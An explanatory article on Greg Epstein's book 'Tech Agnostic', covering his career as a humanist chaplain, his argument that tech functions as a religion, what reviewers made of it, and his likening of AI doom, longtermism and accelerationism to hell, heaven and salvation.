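# Greg M. Epstein's "Tech Agnostic": technology as a religion, and AI doom as one of its beliefs

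## Who is Greg Epstein, and how did he come to write about technology?

Greg M. Epstein is the humanist chaplain at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he does for nonreligious students and staff roughly what a priest or rabbi does for believers. In *Tech Agnostic*, which MIT Press published in October 2024, he argues that the digital industry, with its culture and promises, has become the world's most powerful religion, and that people should reform it rather than abolish it. He calls all of this "Tech" and treats artificial intelligence as interchangeable with it. He describes predictions that AI will save or destroy humanity as this religion's heaven and hell. A chaplain is an unusual critic of AI, but Epstein works on two campuses that train many of the industry's engineers and founders, and some of those founders were already describing their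 products as gods. AI companies have since sought out clergy themselves. ABC News, in *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), reported that Anthropic had consulted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Chris Olah, one of the company's co-founders, told an audience at the Vatican that the moral questions around AI "are not questions a lab can answer".

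### From religious studies to a humanist congregation

Epstein has been an atheist for nearly all his adult life but has spent most of it around religion. He studied religion and Chinese at the University of Michigan and wondered whether to become a Buddhist or Taoist priest. Instead he trained for five years as a secular humanist rabbi, including 18 months in Jerusalem and Tel Aviv, he wrote in *Is Technology Worthy of Our Faith?* (2024), an essay for the science magazine Nautilus. His teacher was Sherwin Wine, the Michigan rabbi who founded Humanistic Judaism in the 1960s to keep Jewish culture and community without belief in a god. The Harvard Chaplains page *Greg Epstein* gives 2005 as the year of his ordination and lists a master's degree from Harvard Divinity School.

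Epstein uses some of that training almost unchanged in the later book. He learned to read sacred texts as human creations that reflect human needs, and he reads Silicon Valley's manifestos the same way. His teachers asked the class who counts as a Jew, and settled on anyone who identifies with the history, culture and fate of the Jewish people. A person who talks about Jewish history and uses the word "we" probably qualifies, whatever they believe. In *Tech Agnostic* he applies the same test to "tech humanists", people who reject the industry's doctrines but still feel they share its fate.

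The Pluralism Project's *Humanist Chaplaincy at Harvard & MIT* traces the post of humanist chaplain at Harvard to 1974 and to Thomas Ferrick, a former Catholic priest who had lost his faith. At Harvard Divinity School's *Humanity Meets AI Symposium* (2025), Epstein said he decided on the day he met Ferrick that he wanted to do the same work. He became Ferrick's assistant and succeeded him when Ferrick retired in 2005. Some biographies have Epstein starting in 2004, presumably because they count the assistantship. Neither Harvard nor MIT pays him a salary. He told Jennifer Bardi, in *The Humanist Interview with Greg Epstein*, that people tend to think he is joking about this. Donors fund the work, much as churches and synagogues fund their own campus clergy.

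His first book, *Good Without God* (2009), was a bestseller about what nonreligious people do believe. The title is also his short definition of humanism, the pursuit of an ethical and meaningful life without the supernatural. He thought that secular activists complained too much about religion's flaws and rarely asked what should replace it, and he built a congregation as his own answer to that question.

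That congregation was the Humanist Hub, which grew out of the Harvard chaplaincy and ran from 2013 to 2018. It served "atheists, agnostics, and allies", held more than a thousand meetings and had a secular Sunday school for children. Student groups met weekly, and there were events for local professionals nearly every day, on subjects from racial justice to Islam and secularism. Epstein says the Hub had hundreds of members and thousands of donors, and raised millions of dollars.

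The Hub closed in 2018. Epstein has since concluded from its end that many of the secular young people he hoped to serve already belonged to a kind of congregation, technology, a realization that MIT's page *Greg Epstein* describes as decisive. In the book he argues that a few hundred or even a few thousand people can hardly build an alternative to religious life when investors have put trillions of dollars into technological ones. He had also noticed that Facebook's 2017 mission statement, about building community and bringing the world closer together, was close to how he had imagined congregations as a rabbinical student.

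Epstein gave Bardi a more mundane account in 2018. He said his new duties at MIT meant a reorganization, with more effort going to the two campuses and public events only about once a month. The old pace was "not for the faint of heart", and the entire budget came from donations. He was still hoping to buy a building near MIT. So he may have come to the idea that Tech had outcompeted the Hub partly in hindsight. Even if he already had the idea then, the closure of one donor-funded congregation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is weak evidence for a claim about the whole world, though it helps explain how he came to the thesis.

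The Humanist Hub announced his appointment at MIT on 24 April 2018, citing a "crisis of ethics in technology" as one reason for the new post. According to *MIT welcomes its first-ever humanist chaplain* (2018) in The Tech, he wanted students who were working hard to found startups or land jobs at famous companies to put as much energy into asking why they wanted to succeed, and he started a weekly group to discuss this. He has said that the idea behind *Tech Agnostic* first occurred to him when the MIT invitation came. The idea was that Silicon Valley had overtaken religion as the largest influence on how people understand being human.

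### TechCrunch and the making of the book

In 2019 and 2020 Epstein was the first "ethicist in residence" at TechCrunch, a news site that covers startups and the technology business. Over 18 months he produced nearly 40 in-depth pieces on the ethics of particular technologies and companies. The podcast *Can Big Tech Be Healed?* connects the job to his campus work, where students around him revered Elon Musk and he wanted to know how a chaplain could counsel such people to build more humane products.

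One of the pieces, "Will the Future of Work Be Ethical?", appeared on 28 November 2019. It grew out of an MIT conference on emerging technologies and the future of work that he attended that summer, early in his research for the book. As he went home after the first day, the subway card reader rejected his pass with the message "Not Enough Value", and for a split second he thought it meant his worth as a human being. He retells the moment in the introduction to *Tech Agnostic* because it fits his argument about motive. Drawing on the psychotherapist Alice Miller, he says that many high achievers learn as children that they are lovable only if they are outstanding. He thinks this fear of lacking intrinsic worth drives much of the industry's wish to transcend ordinary human life. This is a conjecture about the psychology of a very large group of people. Hearing students' anxieties all day as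 a chaplain puts him in a good position to form it, but doesn't give him a good way to test it.

Over several years of research, Epstein conducted nearly two hundred interviews with venture capitalists, chief executives, gig workers, labor activists, psychotherapists, clergy and historians. He wrote most of the text between 2021 and 2023. He told Justin Hendrix, in *Salvation, Abundance, Apocalypse* (2024), that he could have finished two or three years sooner if he had cared less about storytelling. In almost every chapter, he tries to tell the story of someone who shows both how technology became a religion and how a person might resist its worst tendencies.

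Chris Gilliard, a privacy researcher in Detroit, is the most prominent of these figures. He guards his own privacy closely, and agreed to a two-day visit only after Epstein arranged a joint interview with Gilliard's favorite comic-book artist, Jim Starlin. Gilliard showed him a city where thousands of surveillance cameras watch residents, largely, in Epstein's telling, so that suburban visitors will feel safe. He argued that the technological apocalypse people are waiting for is already here and "just unevenly distributed". Payton Croskey, who had recently graduated from Princeton in computer science and African American studies, was more hopeful. She imagines an "augmented undercommons", a parallel space for people who refuse to live under technological surveillance. The climate-policy scholar Leah Stokes objected to the industry's promises on more practical grounds. Epstein told Publishers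 Weekly that, according to Stokes, people already know how to eliminate 75% of emissions and do not need an AI "magic bullet" to do it.

An exchange with two other interviewees shows the strengths and limits of this method. Mar Hicks, a historian of computing, wrote to Epstein that tech had expanded "to take over nearly every aspect of our lives". Epstein asked Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Obama, how one might measure that. Furman pointed out that neither the technology companies' share of the economy nor their share of the stock market would capture all the ways General Motors or a corner store uses technology. He suggested keeping Hicks's sentence without a number, since it "seems true". To his credit, Epstein prints the exchange, but at this point a claim about the most powerful force in the world rests on the agreement of two well-informed people.

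OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Epstein was writing the book. He concedes in the introduction that readers in late 2024 may feel that AI, rather than tech in general, is the real religion, so he uses "tech" to include AI. By December 2024 he was joking that 2021–23 was "ancient history".

Epstein has also had to defend the word "agnostic" in his title. When Publishers Weekly asked whether an agnostic is just someone who can't make up their mind, he said he had thought so until he met the writer Lesley Hazleton, who finds joy in admitting that not everything is knowable. He calls himself an atheist about traditional gods but an agnostic about Tech, because some of its products deserve trust and it can be hard to know in advance which ones.

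From October 2024, he promoted the book mostly to people who already had doubts about Silicon Valley. Three days after the US presidential election, he spoke to Hendrix, who edits the nonprofit site Tech Policy Press, and guessed that many listeners were the "tech humanists" and "apostates" he had written about. Douglas Rushkoff interviewed him later that month for the podcast Team Human (*The Silicon Valley Religion*, 2024). The Secular Student Alliance hosted him for a webinar in January (*How Technology Became the World's Most Powerful Religion*, 2025), and he also appeared on the podcast of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against harmful technology design. His interview on Super Data Science (*Tech is Our New Religion And It Needs Reformation*), by contrast, reached people who build the technology he writes about. The book won a 2024 Porchlight Business Book Award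 in the category for big ideas and new perspectives, which some introductions have overstated as best business book of the year.

### His work since the book

Epstein is a chaplain at both Harvard and MIT, although at least one reviewer has mistakenly called him a former chaplain. Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, describes him as serving at both universities in *Introducing the 2026-27 class of Shorenstein Fellows*, and so does Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. As a Shorenstein Fellow, he plans collaborations between academics, journalists and people in popular culture to encourage critical thinking and interfaith dialogue about AI.

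The dialogue part began earlier, in the fall of 2025, when Epstein started a series of conversations with religious, spiritual and ethical leaders about the role of Silicon Valley. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, supported the work. The project is based on the assumption that people can make useful technology without making an object of worship or a "would-be-God". It is more concrete than the book's call for a reformation, and it gives traditional clergy a larger part.

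At Harvard Divinity School in February 2025, Epstein also clarified what he means by agnosticism about AI. He said that he cannot stop people who say they are building gods and "can't prove that they're not right". He would ask them, as he would ask anyone confident about a god, what they stand to gain from the belief.

### The movements he criticizes

Epstein's criticism of AI covers several ideas that overlap and sometimes conflict. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. AI doomerism is an often hostile label for the view that advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. Epstein applies the label to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI.

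Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Some prioritize risks from AI, and others prioritize poverty and disease. Epstein does not make this distinction when he refers to "the effective altruist movement and other doomers". Many effective altruists also hold a view called longtermism, which says that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it.

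Accelerationists want companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible because they believe progress saves and improves lives, and they usually regard doomers as opponents. Epstein's main example is the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" contains the words "we believe" 113 times, by Epstein's count. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and changes life beyond recognition. Its best-known prophet, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects people to escape death by uploading their minds to computers.

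## In what sense does Epstein say that tech is a religion, and do reviewers agree?

In the introduction to *Tech Agnostic*, Epstein asks whether he means literally that tech is a religion or has written one long, annoying metaphor, and answers "Yes." He explained more fully to Hendrix that he thinks people who look at tech as a religion will understand its place in their lives better than people who call it an industry. He does not mean that tech is a religion in the same sense as Way of the Future, a church that the self-driving-car engineer Anthony Levandowski registered for the worship of AI. In the book, he claims only that "we don't currently have a better concept than religion" for how technology affects the world today.

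Epstein argues that it is useful to think of tech as a religion because most people, believers included, already know how to doubt one, since nobody worships every god. He wants them to doubt Silicon Valley in the same way, which he thinks they fail to do because they associate technology with reason and progress. If a new church had won a billion followers in one generation and they spent all day at its altars, he says, everyone would question it.

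This part of the argument works even if tech only resembles a religion. But the book's subtitle calls tech the world's most powerful religion, which can be true only if tech is one. A lot therefore depends on how Epstein defines "religion."

### A definition modeled on Christianity

Epstein defines a religion as a combination of institutions, cultures, identities, rituals, values and beliefs through which people bind themselves together and find meaning in a world that might otherwise seem to have none. The definition doesn't mention gods, and Epstein himself built a congregation without one. He also cites John Haught, a Catholic theologian, who says that people have turned to religion for reassurance about fate, death and shame, and have felt carried away by another, inexhaustible dimension of reality. Epstein suggests that the internet does the same. The comparison is weak because Haught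 meant a reality that believers take to be ultimate, and getting absorbed in YouTube for an evening rarely involves any belief about ultimate reality.

Epstein acknowledges that his model of religion is biased toward Christianity. Christians, he writes, created the modern concept of religion and applied it to other traditions in a way that made their own look like the norm. Hinduism and Buddhism did not start out as "religions" in this sense. He uses the concept deliberately, because he wants readers to notice how much power Christianity gained by becoming the template. He asked Robert Sharf, a professor of Buddhist studies at Berkeley whose courses he had taken as an undergraduate, what method to follow. Sharf told him that the study of religion requires no special method.

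How closely tech resembles a religion depends on which religion it is compared with. A researcher who looks for heaven, hell, prophets and an apocalypse will find more parallels in Silicon Valley than one who starts from a tradition centered on law or on rites for ancestors. Some of the resemblance may arise simply because American engineers borrow from the stories around them. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an extract from the book, Epstein instead says that tech culture recycles religious tropes because humans evolved these patterns to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future. If he is right, though, the same patterns should turn up in any movement that makes large enough promises, and finding them in tech would be less remarkable.

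Epstein also wavers on what a religion needs. In the book he says that dogma is an afterthought for many deeply religious people, and that he has always considered practices more important than beliefs. But in *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"* (2024), an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, he said that for tech to count as a religion "it has to have the theology".

### One "tech", many technologies

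Epstein separates tech from technology, which he considers about as old as humanity. He suggests that technology's history began with midwifery, which early humans needed once their larger brains had made it unsafe to give birth alone. The word "tech" became common in the 1980s, when Americans began to talk about personal computers and "hi-tech" goods. It also has no plural. "There are many technologies. But there is only one tech," he told the IET, the engineering institution.

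Epstein uses "tech" to mean digital products and the convictions behind them. These convictions include the wish to connect everyone, make every fact knowable and keep everyone under observation, and the faith that engineers can build machines that surpass us. He refuses to call tech an industry because every sizable industry now depends on it.

The breadth of this concept is a problem. Epstein bases the size of the religion on the billions of people who use phones and apps, but he takes much of its content from the far smaller number who believe that technology will defeat death. His totals include, for example, a nurse who checks her shifts on an app and has never heard of the singularity. Many medieval Christians also knew little theology, but they knew that they were Christians, whereas the nurse would not think of herself as belonging to a religion.

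### Beliefs, practices and community

The first of the book's three parts deals with beliefs. Epstein calls a religion's large story its theology and the specific beliefs that depend on it, such as a heaven or a hell, its doctrines. He also gives tech two symbols, the "hockey stick" graph and the invisible hand of the market, as counterparts to Christianity's crucifix and Judaism's Star of David. The graph's line runs flat and then shoots upward, as founders hope their profits and user numbers will. Aza Raskin, who co-hosted the podcast episode, thought the graph was exactly the right symbol because it expresses a belief he knows from Silicon Valley, that whatever goes viral is good.

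The second part, on practices, covers hierarchy, ritual and apocalypse. On hierarchy, Epstein argues that tech, like older religions, makes life easier for some people by making it harder for others. The journalist Preston Gralla, in his *Book Review* for The Arts Fuse, singles out this chapter and repeats some of its numbers: more than 83% of tech executives are white, 80% are men, and white men control 93% of venture capital dollars. Most coders were women until the personal computer made the work lucrative. These facts show serious inequality, but they do little to show that tech is a religion, since law firms and banks have steep hierarchies too.

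Epstein's main example of ritual is the phone, which he calls a "stained-glass black mirror altar". In *The Weird Worship of Tech That Demands Serious Questioning*, he says that people bow to it at least 150 times a day on average. Elsewhere he says "a couple hundred times" and includes himself. Yet in the book he reports opening his own phone 532 times in a week, or 76 times a day. He may be counting different things, but the figures are less exact than they appear.

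The podcast's hosts disputed Epstein's comparison of the phone to an altar. Daniel Barcay said that prayer is contemplative, whereas his phone draws him into compulsive clicking. Epstein replied that both can be ways to dissociate from stress. This treats prayer as an escape, a description many people who pray would reject, and by the same reasoning drinking alcohol would resemble prayer too. Raskin agreed with Barcay that phone use is a compulsion, but he offered Epstein a better parallel, which is that people who scroll through TikTok or Facebook rely on them to do part of the work of making sense of the world, as people used to rely on religion.

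In the third part, on community, Epstein looks for reformers and describes them in the vocabulary of church history, so whistleblowers and labor activists appear alongside "heretics", "apostates" and "Cassandras". The religious terms are useful here because a heretic, unlike an infidel, disputes the faith from inside, much as a whistleblower does with a company. An engineer who reports her own company usually has some loyalty to what it claimed to stand for, which helps explain why her colleagues may resent her more than they resent an outside critic.

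### What the critics of the 1990s had already said

Epstein describes a first wave of writing comparing tech to religion that began in the late 1980s, and he draws on each of its main authors.

The media critic Neil Postman argued in *Technopoly* (1992) that Western societies had been moving their hopes from religion to science and engineering since the eighteenth century. He thought Americans were the first people to hand their whole culture over to technology. Postman also noted that technology differs from religion because it works whether or not people believe in it, as when planes fly and penicillin cures infections. Epstein concedes this and says that faith begins when someone presents a tool as *the* solution to the problem of being human. That seems right, but the religion would then consist only of the industry's grandest promises and exclude most of its billions of devices. After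 the interview, Raskin said that Epstein had been a little too dismissive of what the technology can do, and Barcay agreed.

Epstein borrows from the historian David Nye's *American Technological Sublime* (1994) the idea that machines can produce the awe and terror that people otherwise find in religion or at the edge of a canyon. Nye's examples range from bridges and skyscrapers to the atomic bomb and the Apollo program, and his book ends with Las Vegas. Epstein says that we have since become "human casinos", each with a slot machine in our pocket. The concept fits a rocket launch better than a phone, since few people feel awe at something they check so routinely.

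David Noble made a stronger claim in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), that technological ambition and the longing for spiritual perfection have the same source. He traced their shared history back to antiquity. Noble hoped that people would give up their otherworldly dreams and put their skills to humane use. Epstein says the opposite happened, and his own program is close to Noble's.

In a paper of the same year, the theologians Harvey Cox and Anne Foerst examined a prediction by Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, that there would be a computerized form of life as far above humans as humans are above lifeless chemistry. They classed this as eschatology, the branch of theology about the final destiny of humanity and the world. When Epstein interviewed Foerst in 2022, she did not dispute that today's tech is a religion, but she called it "not a particularly satisfying" one.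 Epstein also draws on the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich, who did fieldwork in the 1990s among scientists trying to create artificial life at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. Nearly all of them were atheists or otherwise nonreligious, but one told Helmreich that science played the role of religion in his life, and many thought of themselves as gods of their simulated worlds.

Epstein says his book is new because it is about tech, not technology in general. The change of scale since the 1990s is probably a better argument for the book's novelty. The scientists Helmreich studied ran simulations at one institute, while the people Epstein quotes run some of the largest companies in the world. The first-wave writers were also working before smartphones.

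### Sport, work and the objection from capitalism

When Epstein asked people what else resembles a religion, they suggested things such as politics, Bitcoin, veganism, the Grateful Dead, elk hunting and South Indian cinema. He does not deny the resemblances, and he agrees with the journalist Derek Thompson that work has become a religious pursuit for many Americans. But he argues that tech has greater reach. A football team or a sneaker brand affects few people, or many people in only a small part of their lives, and so would be a "minor to middling" cult. Tech has billions of customers who use its products almost every minute. MIT News, summarizing a Boston Globe interview with him, reports that he reaches the same verdict on the American workplace and CrossFit.

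The reach this reply relies on can show that tech is more powerful than football, but not that either is a religion. Electricity also reaches billions of people at every hour, but people don't find the meaning of life in it. Work and nationalism are stronger rivals to tech than football is, and reach doesn't rule them out. Work fills most of the waking day for much of the world's adult population. Nationalism has anthems, flags, martyrs, sacred sites and holidays, it gives hundreds of millions of people an identity and a common story, and many have died for it. It fits Epstein's definition at least as well as tech does. He could accept all this, since he doubts that anyone can compare religions in a perfectly correct way. But then calling tech a religion means less than it first appears to, and his argument depends on the individual parallels.

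Many of his interviewees raised a different objection, that tech is just a part of capitalism and capitalism is the real religion. In the book, Epstein answers that technology came first, since people had spears and aqueducts long before capitalism. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because he has just insisted that his subject is tech, which by his own account is only a few decades old. In interviews, he says instead that "tech ate capitalism", so that no form of capitalism is left that isn't technological.

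Charles Barbour of Western Sydney University disputes the history behind this in *Technology will never be a god* (2025). He says that Epstein treats Silicon Valley as the first form of capitalism to present itself as an ethical or spiritual mission, when capitalism has always done so. Eighteenth-century writers defended *doux commerce*, the idea that trade makes people gentler, and the founders of neoliberalism also saw the market as a moral project. Barbour suggests that Adam Smith's invisible hand is a secular version of Providence.

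Barbour's point is a problem for Epstein because the invisible hand is one of the two symbols he assigns to tech. If it is a religious symbol, it was one two centuries before the microchip. The point is less of a problem for the general idea that economic life can take a religious form. It suggests that tech is a recent denomination of an older faith. To show that tech is more than that, Epstein would need to identify beliefs that ordinary capitalism lacks, and the best candidates are the hopes for digital immortality and a machine god.

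### What reviewers made of the thesis

Most reviewers found the comparison useful, but only some accepted it as a fact about tech. Phillip Ashby, writing in the Journal of Technology Education in May 2026, went furthest. He said tech's rich and influential leaders belong to a system that works as a religion does "in every meaningful sense". He saw the same religious patterns in decisions to adopt new technology in schools, and said they directly affect technology teachers. Mike Goodwin's review in the Presbyterian Outlook was also favorable, and he thought the part on theology and doctrine was the most substantial.

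Erhardt Graeff's *Tech Agnostic book review* (2025) is more measured, and perhaps the most useful on what the comparison adds. Graeff, who studies technology as culture, says scholars like him often miss the importance of belief. He argues that hucksters only partly explain people's irrational views about technology, because those views belong to value systems that outlive any one trend. But he learned nothing new about tech's ethical failings, thought the main argument could have been an essay, and gave the book three stars out of five.

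Kirkus Reviews (2024) called the book "wide-ranging, provocative, and energetic". Penguin Random House's sales page quotes that sentence but omits the review's judgment that Epstein's case "is not really persuasive" and that many of his connections are tenuous. Barbour similarly sees "heuristic value" in the idea of tech as a religion, but says Epstein starts to grasp for any link he can find and loses the central argument among them. The sales page also quotes The Economist, which thought Epstein was at his best when he brought religious scholarship to his research on tech.

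In Turkey, Derya Yılmaz reviewed the book for the Journal of Ibn Haldun Studies in January 2026 and recommended it to researchers on technology and religion. Yılmaz notes that Epstein supports his account of ritual with sociologist Émile Durkheim's concept of "collective effervescence", the excitement people feel when they gather for a rite. The concept is an odd match for scrolling, which people mostly do alone.

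The book won awards from Porchlight, a business bookseller, and the Artificiality podcast. Even Porchlight, after calling tech's dominance indisputable in its award announcement, asks whether it "can really be considered a religion".

### The reformation

Epstein is agnostic about tech, so he rejects "tech atheism" as a remedy. He also admits that he doesn't know what would replace the tech religion if people destroyed it. He wants a reformation, and in his essay for Nautilus he takes modern reformers as his models. They are Martin Luther King Jr., the Israeli group Rabbis for Human Rights, which defends Palestinian rights, and Lama Rod Owens, who is trying to make Buddhism more inclusive. All of them stayed in their traditions and were honest about the injustices there.

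The blogger Paulo Pinto (2026), in *A Sermon Without a Congregation*, objects that the historical Reformation lasted more than a century and led to wars that killed millions. This matters less than Pinto thinks because Epstein's model is King, though Epstein did choose the word "reformation", which most readers connect with Luther. Pinto's better objection is that Payton Croskey's "augmented undercommons", which Epstein admires, is a separate space and so a secession rather than a reformation.

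The book's closing chapter, "Tech Agnosticism is a Humanism", contains a manifesto. Epstein asks readers to see tech's hierarchies as products of a religious ideology and to flatten them. He also asks them to reconsider their own tech rituals, honor the heretics and Cassandras, and let humanists and spiritual practitioners shape the culture of the future. Graeff found the word "agnostic" convincing and now applies it to himself, since he considers his ambivalence a choice rather than a cop-out.

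Epstein's solutions convinced fewer reviewers than his diagnosis did. Gralla, who thinks the diagnosis is on target, calls the solutions "bland, vague, and toothless". He complains that Epstein wants flatter hierarchies but never says how to get them. He compares the advice to the Catholics of the 1960s who hoped that guitars at mass would help reform the church, though the guitars did nothing to stop priests from abusing children. Gralla sees tech as "a hard-nosed business", not a religion, and thinks only strict regulation and determined prosecutors can restrain it. Yılmaz also finds the solutions superficial and the concrete policies unclear. Goodwin concedes that the manifesto may seem insufficient to some readers but prefers it to resignation.

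Gralla's comparison undermines Epstein's thesis less than he seems to intend. The Catholic Church is a religion, and it also needed prosecutors. An organization can inspire devotion and still be a business, so calling tech a business does not refute Epstein's claim that it is a religion. It does suggest that calling tech a religion is a poor guide to what governments should do.

Epstein told Hendrix in November 2024 that tech needs guardrails, "real regulations" and "real breaking up of the biggest and most overwhelming powers". This is close to what Gralla demands, and it answers the charge that Epstein relies on moral appeals alone. But the case for breaking up a company rests on its market power and conduct, and a regulator could make it without mentioning religion. In the United States, comparing tech to a religion could even weaken the case, since the Constitution gives religions special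 protection from the state. Epstein did not tell Hendrix which companies he would break up, or under what law.

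## Why does he compare AI doom, longtermism and accelerationism to religious beliefs?

If tech has beliefs that ordinary capitalism lacks, the best place to look for them is in what people in AI say about the future. Epstein compares their predictions to hell, heaven and salvation because he thinks they affect an audience in the same way. He told Hendrix that religions describe an afterlife partly to give people hope, but that heavens and hells are also "motivational claims". People who fear hell, or fear missing out on heaven, will support a theology they would otherwise criticize. Epstein adds that absolute rulers have used the promise of paradise to tell suffering subjects to stop complaining and obey. So each comparison depends both on how similar the two beliefs are and on whether anyone uses the AI version to gain money or obedience.

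### Doom as hell

In the book's introduction, Epstein writes that effective altruists and the billionaires who fund them see "no less than" a 10% chance that "Godlike" AI will kill everyone on Earth within a hundred years. He classes this belief as "Tech Hell". His endnote cites a list of pressing world problems from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career-advice organization. In interviews he also mentions *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord.

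Ord estimates a one in ten chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. That covers extinction, and also outcomes in which people survive but civilization can never recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) had already used the term this broadly in *Astronomical Waste*. So on Ord's numbers, the chance that AI kills everyone must be lower than 10%. The words "no less than" also present his rough guess as a minimum, though he warns that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

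The correction doesn't make Ord's forecast much less frightening. The outcomes that Epstein leaves out are the ones that most resemble hell, because the survivors would live in a condition they could never escape. Extinction is a poor match for hell, which in traditional Christian teaching punishes individuals for sin or unbelief and spares the faithful, because an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who had warned about it.

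Epstein also says that a preacher of doom claims to be the only one who can help his listeners avoid the precipice, which gives them every reason to follow him. Ord doesn't claim this, and he asks governments, scientists and ordinary citizens to reduce the risk. The description fits some AI companies better, since several of their founders have warned of catastrophe while raising money to build the technology. Epstein comes close to this point in the introduction, where he says the tech religion promises "that it alone can save us because it alone can destroy us".

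Epstein accepts that the danger may be real. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, he said that tech, unlike certain religions, has a "non-zero chance of actually causing an apocalypse".

### Longtermism as heaven

In Epstein's account, longtermism's heaven is a distant future in which trillions of digital beings live on the power of faraway stars. He objects that people working toward it can dismiss climate change, racism and the oppression of women as distractions. His main source is Bostrom's paper. As Epstein reads it, anyone who doesn't "pump billions into the coffers of AI leaders" is denying life to future AI people and might be committing genocide. He told Publishers Weekly that, in Bostrom's view, if we fail to bring these beings into existence "we are essentially murdering them".

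Bostrom does begin with an enormous estimate of the potential lives lost by delaying space settlement. He counts about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He supposes that each star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second and simulating one human mind takes about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives room for 10³⁸ minds, so roughly that many potential lives are lost for every century of delay in settling the region. Even counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, more than ten trillion are lost for each second of delay.

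Bostrom rejects the conclusion that humanity should hurry as much as possible, though he admits that this seems to support it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while realistic delays would last years or decades, so whether humanity ever reaches them matters far more than when. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concludes that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should put safety before speed. He never calls delay murder or genocide. Epstein mistakes the first step of the argument for its conclusion, and someone who followed Bostrom's advice might well want to stop funding AI leaders for a while. Longtermists generally read the paper as Bostrom does. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they usually use that phrase for the loss from never expanding into space, for example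 because of extinction, rather than the loss from arriving late.

Bostrom's paper gives some reason to move quickly, but it comes from concern for people alive now. He considers a moral view on which we owe something only to people who exist or will exist anyway. Rapid progress matters more on this view, because people alive today may die of old age before they can benefit from it. If none of them could live long enough to benefit, each of them would lose about 40 years of life on average to extinction. Bostrom puts that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and says preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

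Epstein still has a point about people alive today. Bostrom tells standard utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four", which makes helping a hungry family a low priority. On the podcast, Aza Raskin argued that people can justify any amount of harm in pursuit of an infinite future good, and Epstein agreed. Longtermists reply that they value future people as much as present ones, not more, and that an AI catastrophe in the coming decades would kill people who are already born. Many also give to the poor. Ord founded Giving What We Can, which first focused on global poverty and whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities.

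Longtermism also lacks what probably motivates believers in heaven most, the expectation of going there themselves. A longtermist who gives up income for the sake of people in a million years will not live among them.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron made a more personal criticism, telling Epstein that when someone's goal is a society for future cyborgs, it suggests they lack real flesh-and-blood relationships. She meant the kind the philosopher Martin Buber described, in which people meet each other as more than objects. Epstein told Hendrix that she was referring to people like Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Her criticism may be true of some of them, but it is a guess about their private lives, and someone with close relationships could also accept every step of Bostrom's argument.

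Epstein extends the comparison to effective altruism as a whole. On Super Data Science, he recalled asking the leaders of Harvard's effective altruism group about their beliefs and finding at most one who was traditionally religious. He thinks they put their faith in data to tell people exactly how to live and donate. He called Bankman-Fried the movement's "Jesus figure" and the philosopher William MacAskill its Paul, asking listeners to imagine a Jesus who had $27 billion and was his movement's biggest funder. Constantine, the Roman emperor with whom Epstein's book opens, is a better comparison for Bankman-Fried, because his backing helped turn a minor faith into a dominant one.

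### Accelerationism as salvation

Marc Andreessen's views are easier to compare to religion, because he chose much of the religious vocabulary himself. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 constantly repeats "we believe", like a creed. In passages that 404 Media quotes, he calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" and adds that "we are literally making sand think". He also believes that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation will spiral upward forever. Fortune (2023) noted that he says almost nothing about the market crashes of the past few centuries. Epstein overreaches when he writes that investors like Andreessen pronounce themselves the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. In the manifesto, that phrase heads a list of other people whose work Andreessen recommends.

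The manifesto's most notorious claim is that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Epstein says Andreessen "makes the same case" as Bostrom, but they disagree about speed, and Andreessen is talking about patients, while Bostrom counts people who never come to exist. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), Andreessen says medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what humans and machines could achieve together. Raskin told Epstein that people in Silicon Valley speak of an "invisible graveyard", filled with everyone who will die if new drugs and self-driving cars come too slowly.

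Andreessen's argument is religious in how it treats disagreement, though its aim of saving patients is ordinary. By calling delay murder, he turns a regulator who wants more testing into a sinner. Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to invent a cure in time, and a faster AI industry might also cause deaths. Andreessen's accusation is closer to Epstein's account of how religious threats work than anything in Ord or Bostrom. Andreessen denies that his vision is utopian, but Meyer (2023) rejects that denial in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

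Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in 2022 that "abundance is our birthright". Epstein likens this to "be fruitful and multiply", but the resemblance is weak, since the command in Genesis is about having children and plenty of secular politicians promise abundance. He is more convincing when he compares Altman's fundraising to the prosperity gospel, whose preachers teach that God wants believers to be rich and that giving money to the preacher is the first step. In 2024, according to Epstein, Altman was asking for $5 trillion to $7 trillion to build data centers, and he called his company's inventions miraculous while sitting in Harvard's Memorial Church. Unlike a congregation, though, investors get shares in return. Epstein also suggested a plainer motive on Super Data Science, that OpenAI was burning through its cash and needed the money to survive.

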